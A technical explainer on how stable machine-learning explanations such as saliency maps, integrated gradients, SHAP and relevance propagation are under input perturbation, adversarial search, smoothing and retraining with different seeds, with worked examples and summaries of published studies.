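# Testing whether model explanations are robust: input perturbation, retraining, influence functions and maximum mean discrepancy

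## What is being tested when an explanation is checked for robustness?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a refusal or a diagnosis. Large models contain millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell why a model produced a particular output just by reading them. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model and an input and return an account of the output. That account is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution. For images, the features are pixels, and people usually draw the numbers as a heatmap called a saliency map.

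A robustness check makes a specified change to the input, the model, the training data or the explanation method's settings, and measures how much the explanation changes in response; a more stable explanation changes less.

Companies have used explanations of this kind for years. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Those already using explanations most often used feature attribution. The main readers were the engineers who built the models, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators.

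### What can vary

It helps to write an explanation as a function, E(x, f, s), where x is the input, f is the trained model and s stands for the settings of the explanation method. The model is itself the product of a training run:

f = train(D, h, r)

Here D is the training data and h is the hyperparameters, the settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the optimizer. The random seed r is a number that determines the random elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write a model as a function of its seed alone, which is reasonable when D and h are fixed. A test can vary any of these arguments, hold the others fixed, and compare E before and after.

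The seed is the argument a user has least reason to think about, but it can change the explanation for a refused loan. Under the American rule described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), a creditor that refuses an application must state its principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it scored. (The consumer-finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still stands.) A credit model might use both annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which in lending data typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. Caraker and colleagues note that if the lender trains the same model on the same data with 20 different seeds, a standard attribution method can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio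 first the other half.

An applicant may look for a better-paid job after reading "income" in the notice, or pay off a card after reading "debt". Each notice could be accurate about the model that produced it, but the applicant takes it as information about their own finances, which were identical in every run.

### The explanation methods

For a feature attribution, E returns a vector of d scores, one per feature. There is no known correct vector to check it against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that the d unknown scores have to be derived from a single prediction, so infinitely many vectors fit. Every method has to add assumptions to pick one.

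Gradient saliency scores feature i by the size of the output's slope, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in that feature. This score can mislead because the slope is local. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so saliency makes the feature look nearly irrelevant there.

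Integrated gradients gets around this by averaging the slope along the straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of the features, up to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), so in the example above the feature receives the full 0.993, but this method requires choosing a baseline x′. Sarpong and Commey also use the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the scores are (½, ½). With the baseline (1, 0), they are (0, 1), because only x₂ differs from the input. Both results are correct for their respective comparisons, and the baseline is part of s.

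Shapley-value attribution borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order. The score of feature i is the average change in output at the moment it arrives:

φᵢ = average over all orders of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S is the set of features already revealed and v(S) is the model's output given only those. Since most models cannot run with features missing, v needs a rule for filling the gaps, which is another setting. The exact calculation takes 2^d evaluations and is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the widely used family of faster methods, some of them approximate.

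Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, image models that pass a picture through layers of filters. It weights each feature map Aᵏ from the last such layer by αₖ, the gradient of the class score averaged over that map. The positive part of the weighted sum, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), is a coarse heatmap of the regions that support the class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output with a total relevance of f(x) and sends it backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ. The basic rule is Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, and the total stays the same at every layer down to the input.

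Data attribution scores training examples instead of features. The direct way to score an example z is leave-one-out retraining, which trains one model on D and another on D without z, then takes the difference between their outputs at x. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a spectrum with retraining methods at one end and gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of retraining without doing it, at the other. It says the older retraining methods need a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models.

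Recourse is a counterfactual explanation that tells a person what to change to obtain a different decision. Formally, it is the input c that minimises the distance from the person's current input x, subject to f(c) = 1, where f is the model and 1 is the favourable outcome. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that refuses an applicant and recommends raising their credit score by 50 points. That can take months, and the lender may update the model in that time. The natural robustness check for recourse is therefore whether the new model still accepts c.

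### Input changes, model changes, setting changes

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) sorts robustness checks into three groups, one for each argument of E.

- Input changes: the model stays fixed and the tester perturbs x slightly, in a way that leaves the prediction the same or nearly the same.
- Model changes: x stays fixed and the tester replaces f with another model of similar predictive performance. Changes to the training data belong here, since D reaches the explanation only through f.
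- Setting changes: x and f both stay fixed and the tester alters s. Examples are the baseline in integrated gradients and the number of random samples in LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of x.

The conditions on prediction and performance matter because a changed explanation is worrying only when the decision stays the same. If a small change to an application turned a refusal into an approval, we would want a new explanation.

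The survey's middle group covers very different kinds of model change. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested recourse against several of them. With the original counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues, 96% of recommendations survived small, bounded changes to the model's parameters, but only 50% survived retraining from new initial weights. The bounded changes altered about 1% of the model's test predictions, while retraining altered nearly 5%. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which change was tested.

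The terms researchers use don't make it very clear what a robustness check tests. Mishra and colleagues found "sensitivity" and "robustness" used for much the same idea, and "stability" used for dependence on the explanation method's hyperparameters. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) condenses the metrics in 362 papers into 41 groups. It uses "continuity" for similar inputs yielding similar explanations and "consistency" for agreement across repeated evaluations. Only two of the 41 groups address consistency, while 18 directly address whether the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.

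### Stability and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that returned the same heatmap for every image and every model would pass any robustness check without explaining anything about the models.

An explanation can also be faithful but unstable, and sometimes a faithful one has to be unstable. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that it orders every pair. Among the models that fit the data about equally well, one relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same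 for both. They propose giving up completeness by averaging attributions over many models and reporting a tie.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, and two common measures of it can disagree. Both apply to a rationale, the set of features that an explanation picks out as important. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only those features remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so a large drop is good. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 1), and deleting a feature sets it to 0. The rationale "feature 1" then has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, because deleting either feature alone leaves the output at 1.

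Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third, infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting, from the attribution scores, how the output changes under perturbation. They attribute the conflict to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open, rather than to measurement error. I think a reader can accept that and still find it uncomfortable, because an auditor must then justify the choice case by case.

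On that account, no measure is correct for every purpose, and an auditor has to justify the choice of measure by how people will use the explanation.

### Measuring how far an explanation moved

Stability is easier to measure because it requires only two explanations and a way to measure the distance between them. However, common distance measures can give conflicting results. Here is an invented pair of attributions for one loan applicant, before and after the lender retrains its model.

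| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Number of cards | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loan purpose | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². Here it is 0.04, about 7% of the length of the original vector, so by this measure the vector barely changed.

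Rank correlation compares only the order of the features and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σδᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where δᵢ is the change in rank of feature i and n is the number of features. The squared rank changes add up to 10, which gives 1 − 60/120 = 0.5, a substantial reshuffle. But 8 of that 10 comes from the oldest account and the loan purpose, two features that barely matter in either explanation.

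Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that the two explanations have in common. It is 100% for k = 2 and zero for k = 1. A lender that reports two reasons would send the applicant the same pair as before, but one that reports a single reason would send a different one. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) uses a similar measure, intersection over union, which divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in either set. For the top three features above, intersection over union is 2/4, while top-k overlap is 2/3.

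The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Doubling every score in the "before" column would produce a Euclidean distance of 0.55 but leave rank correlation and top-k overlap at their maximum. The sensible choice of measure depends on what the user sees. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measures a flip rate, the share of texts whose most important word changes after a perturbation, because common explanation interfaces make that word the most prominent. A tester concerned about the worst case can use max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the largest Euclidean distance between the explanation at x and the explanation at any input within a radius r of x.

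All these measures describe the size of a change but not its cause. If a lender adds a month of new applications to D and the top reason changes, a distance of 0.04 does not show which applications were responsible. Leave-one-out retraining would show this by measuring each application's effect, but it requires one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the same effects from a single trained model.

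Comparing explanations two at a time is limited because a retrained model is one draw from many possible ones. Suppose a lender trains 20 models with one optimizer and 20 with another, then explains the same refusal with each model. In one group, half the models attribute the refusal entirely to income and half entirely to debt. In the other, every model attributes it equally to both. The average attribution is the same in both groups, but the explanations an applicant might receive are different. Detecting this difference, and judging whether it exceeds what chance would produce, requires comparing whole distributions, for example with a test based on maximum mean discrepancy.

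## How much can a small change to the input change an explanation?

A change to the input too small to notice can completely reverse an explanation. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) outputs the larger of its two features. When the input moves from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01), the output stays at 1.01, but the attributions change.

| Method | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
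| Gradient saliency | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

Saliency assigns all the attribution to the larger feature because a very small change to the smaller one has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients does the same, because that feature is the larger one all along the line from (0, 0) to the input. Shapley values change much less because they also count what each feature would contribute on its own. At the first input, x₁ contributes 1.01 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second, for an average of 0.51.

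In Euclidean distance, saliency moved by 1.41 and the Shapley scores by only 0.014. The ranking reversed under all three methods, though.

### Measures of sensitivity

Keep the model and the method's settings fixed, and write E(x) for the explanation at x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local Lipschitz measure, which is the largest ratio of explanation change to input change within a distance ε of x:

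L(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The two inputs in the example are 0.014 apart, so this pair alone gives a ratio of 100 for saliency, 101 for integrated gradients and 1 for Shapley values. For saliency, moving from (1 + t, 1) to (1, 1 + t) gives a ratio of 1/t, which grows without limit as the two features get closer to equal.

Max-sensitivity avoids this by leaving out the division. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

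SENS_max(x, r) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖

For saliency on the max model, max-sensitivity never exceeds 1.41, however close the tie. If L(x) is finite (with ε = r), max-sensitivity is at most r · L(x). Yeh and colleagues favor the measure mainly because a tester can estimate it reliably by random sampling. A sample can still miss the worst point, so the estimate is a lower bound.

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean. The version in Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, is

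SENS_avg(x, r) = ∫ D(E(x), E(z)) Pₓ(z) dz, taken over z with ρ(x, z) ≤ r and f(z) = f(x)

where ρ is a distance between inputs, D a distance between explanations and Pₓ a distribution of inputs centred on x. The condition f(z) = f(x) excludes neighbours for which the model gives a different answer.

The maximum change is the better measure when someone might choose the perturbation deliberately, and the mean change is better when the concern is ordinary measurement noise. The two can differ a lot. At (1.01, 1.00), random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each feature flips the saliency about 24% of the time, while an adversary who can move each feature by 0.01 can always flip it.

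Small continuous perturbations mean little for categorical data, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute L(x) only over other real examples in the test set. This check is weaker but takes little computation.

### Random noise and deliberate search

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied their measure to seven explanation methods and found LIME and SHAP generally less stable than the gradient-based ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because they allowed the search for the worst neighbour 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. The shorter search may have understated their instability. But LIME draws fresh random samples on every run, and dividing that noise by a tiny input distance inflates the ratio.

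Their clearest example doesn't depend on this. The search found an almost indistinguishable copy of a photograph of a bull mastiff. A ResNet, a deep image classifier, gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one picture and 0.7307 for the other, but the saliency maps were remarkably different.

The experiment that much of the later work answers is slightly older. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs from the ImageNet collection that a small network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. They explained each one with gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back differences from a reference input. (They also attacked influence functions.)

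The baseline moved every pixel value up or down at random by a fixed amount. With a shift of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods.

The change is less noticeable on screen than that figure suggests. An image at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, while small pockets of importance moved around. A person glancing at the heatmaps might well draw the same conclusion from both, but a program that passes on the top pixels would give different results.

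Deliberate search did much more damage. Formally, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise D(E(x), E(x + δ)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and an unchanged predicted label

The attack starts at the original image and takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases D. Among the images that kept their label, it then returns the explanation that changed most. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three choices of D. Increasing the first lowers the scores of the original top pixels, increasing the second moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and increasing the third concentrates the scores in a region that the attacker picks. They used the third on an image of a trailer truck and moved the focus of the explanation to a cloud above the truck.

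The network uses ReLU units, which output max(0, z), so its slope is constant between kinks, and a gradient search for changes in the slope has a gradient of zero there. The attackers therefore computed their steps on a smoothed copy of the network and used the resulting images to attack the original.

The first two attacks lowered overlap and rank correlation far more than random noise did, and neither changed the network's confidence much. On average across the photographs, the attacks changed integrated gradients explanations the least, but in the max example integrated gradients did no better than saliency.

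### Why small changes can do this

For gradient saliency the explanation is itself a derivative, so its own rate of change is a second derivative. If H is the Hessian of the class score S, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input, then for small δ

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

A linear model has H = 0, so its saliency is the same at every input. Changing the input can change this kind of explanation only if the model is nonlinear.

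To show how the effect depends on the number of features, Ghorbani and colleagues use the simplest curved model, S = g(w·x), where g is a smooth nonlinear function. Its gradient is g′(w·x)w and its Hessian is g″(w·x)wwᵀ, so every feature's score changes by the same proportion:

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, w·δ is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), which gives w·δ = ε Σ|wᵢ|. Training usually keeps the length of w, √Σwᵢ², bounded, but the sum of absolute weights can still grow with the number of features d. If all the weights are equal in size and w has length 1, the sum is √d, which is 28 for a 28 × 28 greyscale digit and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

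If the signs are random, w·δ is a sum of d terms that mostly cancel, and its standard deviation is ε√Σwᵢ², which doesn't depend on d. In this model, a worst-case perturbation therefore has up to √d times the effect of random noise, which fits the large gap in the experiments. Ghorbani and colleagues also found smaller effects on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, than on ImageNet, as expected if the effect grows with d, though they used a different network for each dataset.

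The derivation doesn't explain how features could be reordered. It changes every score by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, and so does a map that divides each score by the total, as the paper's does. The features can change order only if the model has at least two parts that respond differently. For example, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a small input change that switches off the ReLU term moves the gradient from x₁ to x₂.

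In the one-part model, the direction that moves the explanation most also moves the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this need not hold in a two-layer network. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that fragility of the explanation can be orthogonal to fragility of the prediction, which is why an attacker can change one without the other.

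### Is the method or the model unstable?

Saliency measured the slope correctly at both the original and the perturbed input, and the slopes differ because the network is fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues explicitly do not conclude that saliency is a bad method.

The max model supports this view. At (1.01, 1.00), raising x₂ by 0.005 has no effect, so the explanation (1, 0) is exactly right. It misleads only readers who assume that x₂ would still have no effect after a slightly larger change. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports relatively high sensitivity on handwritten digits for its own method, Greedy-AS, which picks out the features that bring an input closest to a different decision. The paper similarly suggests that the model's own sensitivity may be the cause.

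How much instability is acceptable in an explanation depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object in a picture and partly on background noise that varies from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise. Someone using the model to learn about the objects needs one that leaves the noise out, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself.

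A sensitivity score therefore depends on both the explanation method and the model, so a high score alone doesn't show which one to fix. Comparing two methods on the same model and inputs is fair, and in that comparison Shapley values are less sensitive than saliency for the max model.

### Comparing only inputs that the model scores alike

In *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues proposed a way to separate changes caused by the explanation method from changes caused by the model. They object that testers treat two inputs as similar when the inputs look alike or are numerically close, even though the model may treat them quite differently. Their classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies of an image when uniform noise of up to 0.05 was added to each pixel, and 85% when the limit was 0.06. The explanation probably should change in those cases, because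 the model's output has changed.

Their alternative counts x̃ as similar to x only if the two are close and the model gives them close scores:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

Here F_y is the logit of the predicted class y, the raw score before the network converts its scores to probabilities. δ now limits the difference in this score. Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average of ‖E(x) − E(x̃)‖ over such inputs, so lower is better.

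To produce them, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other classifies images as real or generated. They train a new pair for each image they test, using about 1,500 copies of that image. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

They then trained a good and a bad model on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An earlier sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two models, placing integrated gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 model and fourth on the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the explanation method rather than the model.

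I don't think the evidence supports a claim that strong. In the max model, the two inputs have exactly the same output, so they count as similar even with δ = 0, but saliency still flips because the model's slopes differ between them. A consistent ranking could also arise because the definition of OSR doesn't correct for the scale of each method's scores. A method that always returns large numbers would tend to rank badly on any model.

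The experiments are also looser than the definition. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a large δ, and their example images use 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a confidence of 99.9% to about 87%, but the definition does not constrain the other logits. The generator's loss, as printed, even rewards images whose logit falls by the full δ. The tests cover only fairly small image classifiers.

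The warning about noise is still useful, but only for testers who don't check the model's answer after perturbing the input. Ghorbani and colleagues required the predicted label to stay the same, as did Bhatt and colleagues in their definition of average sensitivity. The model's probabilities for the two bull mastiff pictures differed by 0.0001.

### Perturbations that look like real data

Another problem with random noise is that it produces inputs nobody would submit. Real data tend to lie near a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of possible inputs, and a model may behave erratically away from it without affecting any user. In a loan application, for example, changing income without changing the debt-to-income ratio can create an applicant who couldn't exist.

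Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, keep their perturbations close to this surface. They group the validation data into clusters of about ten and represent each cluster by its medoid, the most central real example. To perturb an input, they pick the medoid of a nearby cluster and move the numerical features part of the way towards it, typically 5%. Each categorical feature takes the medoid's value with a similar probability. They generate 100 neighbours this way, discard any that the model classifies differently from the original, and score robustness as the average Spearman correlation between the original input's attribution and those of the remaining neighbours.

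On eight tabular datasets, copying values from a medoid gave higher robustness than adding random noise. Part of the gap may come from the size of the changes, since a random flip always changes a categorical feature, while copying a medoid's value often leaves it unchanged.

Explanations were still often unstable. Vascotto and colleagues combined three attribution methods into one ranking and called an explanation robust if its score and the score predicted from its neighbours were both at least 0.80. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, 62.8% of explanations were robust, 9.2% were uncertain because only the predicted score was below 0.80, and 28.0% were not robust. On a dataset of mushrooms, 98.8% were not robust, although the network classified every training example correctly. They acknowledge that the threshold was too strict for the mushroom dataset, so a cut-off of 0.80 can't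 be interpreted the same way for every dataset.

A low robustness score could still be informative about the model. Vascotto and colleagues trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset. On the HELOC dataset, the networks disagreed about the class of 44% of the inputs with non-robust explanations, compared with 18% of the other inputs. On a dataset of beans, the two rates were similar (4.4% and 4.7%).

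### Smoothing the explanation or the model

If sharp bends in the model cause the trouble, one remedy is to average over them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the saliency for each copy and takes the mean. In general form, with a kernel k(x, z) that gives more weight to points z near x, the smoothed explanation is

E_k(x) = ∫ E(z) k(x, z) dz / ∫ k(x, z) dz

On the max model, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averaged saliency is (0.53, 0.47) before the move and (0.47, 0.53) after it, so the flip nearly disappears.

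Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. In the max model, for random perturbations of the same size, 0.1, the smoothed scores have an infidelity of roughly 0.0045, about half the 0.009 of the original scores (1, 0). This is because both features affect the output over that range, and (1, 0) leaves one of them out. For perturbations of 0.001, the original scores are essentially perfect and the smoothed ones are wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a tension between fidelity at the point x and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood.

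The result therefore depends on the measure. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and the least faithful. They scored faithfulness by setting large groups of pixels to a baseline value, which is a much bigger change than the noise SmoothGrad averages over.

Combining several methods can also smooth explanations. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of a weighted average of two explanations is no higher than the weighted average of their individual average sensitivities. The combination can still be more sensitive than the steadier method alone.

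The other remedy is to train a model that bends less. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that if the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, then moving from x to x′ in a straight line changes the gradient by at most H* · ‖x′ − x‖. In other words, H* is an upper limit on the Lipschitz measure for gradient explanations. They lower the curvature in three ways:

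- Weight decay penalises large weights during training, and their bound on the Hessian grows with the weights.
- Softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), replaces ReLU with a rounded version whose second derivative is at most β/4.
- A Hessian penalty adds the squared size of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate it from random directions.

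Rounding the kink in the max model with β = 10 reduces the ratio of explanation change to input change from 100 to 5. The same change in input now moves the saliency from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52). However, the explanation is steadier because it describes a different model, whose output is 1.07 instead of 1.01.

On CIFAR-10, Dombrowski and colleagues combined all three techniques and added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. They report the average Pearson correlation between the maps before and after adding the noise, which compares the scores rather than their ranks.

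| Method | Ordinary network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate weight decay slightly improved the network's accuracy, while strong settings of any of the three techniques reduced it. The high starting value for relevance propagation isn't necessarily a strength, since a map can also be steady because it depends little on the model, a problem that randomization tests check for.

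Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) appear to find the opposite in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on ‖E(x + ζ) − E(x)‖² for random noise ζ, which makes the explanation vary less around each training image. They report that this made explanations less robust.

The disagreement comes mostly from the measure. Chen and colleagues alter one image to try to reproduce the explanation of another, and they treat a larger remaining distance between the two explanations as greater robustness. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the penalty lowered this distance from 6.9 to 1.3 (in units of 10⁻⁷). But it also lowered the starting distance from 16.9 to 3.6, because the explanations of different images had become more alike. The attack closed a similar share of the gap on both networks, 59% on the original and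 64% on the one trained with the penalty. A network that gave the same explanation for every image would score worst on this measure and best on max-sensitivity.

Their other finding holds up better. The penalty barely changed this network's accuracy on attacked images (35.1% and 35.3%), so training a model to resist attacks on its predictions doesn't determine how well its explanations resist attacks.

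### Predicting the spread without sampling

The same derivatives can estimate how uncertain an explanation is when the input contains measurement error. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, start from the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes ∂Eᵢ/∂xⱼ. If each input feature has independent normal noise with variance σ², then to first order the covariance of the explanation is

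Var(E) ≈ σ² J Jᵀ

For gradient explanations, J is the Hessian again. A tester can compute J once and then predict the spread for any noise level. To check the predictions, Chiaburu and colleagues drew noisy inputs and measured the spread directly for five attribution methods on two small networks, one that classified handwritten digits and one that predicted the fuel consumption of cars.

They found three patterns, and the max model reproduces all of them. For occlusion, which scores a region by covering it and recording the change in output, the measured spread grew with the noise as predicted. Shapley values behave this way on the max model. For saliency on the car data, the predicted and measured spreads were both zero under small noise. The same is true of the max model at (1.5, 1.0), where a small change to the input never changes which feature is larger.

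In the third pattern, which appeared for all the gradient-based methods on the digits, the measured spread stopped shrinking below a certain noise level and stayed high. The max model does the same at exactly (1, 1), where even the tiniest noise makes one feature larger and the saliency either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Chiaburu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's ReLU units because it disappeared when they removed them. An auditor who relied on the formula alone would have reported almost no uncertainty for explanations that in fact varied widely.

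They applied the same approach to the model's weights, replacing J with the slopes of E with respect to each weight. The formula matched the measured spread for every method and both datasets. However, they perturbed only the final layer's weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. Retraining the network from a new random seed changes every layer, usually by far more than a small amount of noise would.

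## How much do explanations change when a model is retrained, and why?

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed gave an early demonstration that a new random seed can change a model's explanations. They repeatedly fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a pretrained image classifier, to detect fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, changing only the seed each time. They then used SHAP to explain each model's predictions.

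To compare two models, they trained a simple classifier to guess which of the two had produced a given explanation. If the classifier is right a fraction M of the time, the consistency of the pair is

C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right. The X-ray models averaged 0.33, so the classifier identified the source about 83% of the time on average. Watson and colleagues ran the same test on models that classify handwritten digits, including a support vector machine, a kernel method that classifies an input by its similarity to training examples.

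| Model | Data | Consistency of SHAP explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 22% |
| Small fully connected network | Digits | 7% |
| ResNet-18 | Digits | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 33% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | X-rays | 34% |

The support vector machine's result suggests that randomness in training causes the changes. Training a support vector machine means solving a problem with a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the data have little effect on the trained model. The support vector machine was also the least accurate of the digit models. Changing the order of the data affected the neural networks about as much as changing the seed did. For integrated gradients on the X-rays, consistency was 20% across seeds and 12% across data orders.

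Consistency can be zero even when the heatmaps look the same. If one model's explanations always scored a single corner pixel 0.001 higher, a good classifier would tell the two sets apart and consistency would fall to zero. The measure therefore shows that two sets of explanations differ, but not by how much. The paper also measures the classifier's accuracy on its own training data, which tends to be too high when each explanation has thousands of pixels. Still, the explanations for the example X-rays differ over the lungs and heart, which would matter to a radiologist, as well as in the background.

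This comparison is a two-sample test built from a classifier, not a maximum mean discrepancy test. Watson and colleagues also tried two standard statistical tests on the digit models, but every p-value rounded to zero, so the tests could not rank the architectures. Consistency was only weakly correlated (−0.3) with sensitivity to input noise, so an explanation method that passes the input checks may still give different explanations after retraining.

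### Two hundred language models per task

A low score like the X-ray models' could partly reflect models that differ in quality or disagree about the answer. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) removed both possibilities in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model (RoBERTa for English, CamemBERT for French), each with a different random seed. The seed set the order of the training texts, the units that training switched off at random, and the initial weights of the final classification layer. They kept only models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and only texts that all those models labelled the same way.

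They explained each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, which has no randomness of its own. If eᵢ is the explanation from model i and ē₋ᵢ is the average explanation from the other models, their measure for one text is

stability = average over i of corr(eᵢ, ē₋ᵢ)

where corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation across the words of the text.

The simplest task used 10,000 ten-word sentences, each containing either "John" or "James", and the model had to identify which name appeared. All the models scored 100%, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly because the name received nearly all the relevance. Shuffling the other words lowered the agreement slightly.

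Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Accuracy stayed perfect, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7. Relevance propagation can only score words that are present, and no word in those sentences identified the class. Loncour and colleagues suspect the remaining agreement comes from position, since words near the start and end of the sentence and near the replacement word received slightly more relevance on average.

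A fairly high stability, such as 0.7, is possible even when models are split evenly over which word matters most. Suppose 100 models each explain a ten-word sentence, and half give all the relevance to one word while the other half give it all to another. Each explanation then has a correlation of about 0.66 with the average of the others, largely because every model gives the remaining eight words no relevance. The plotted explanations for the missing-name class look flat rather than split in two, but the score alone could not distinguish these cases.

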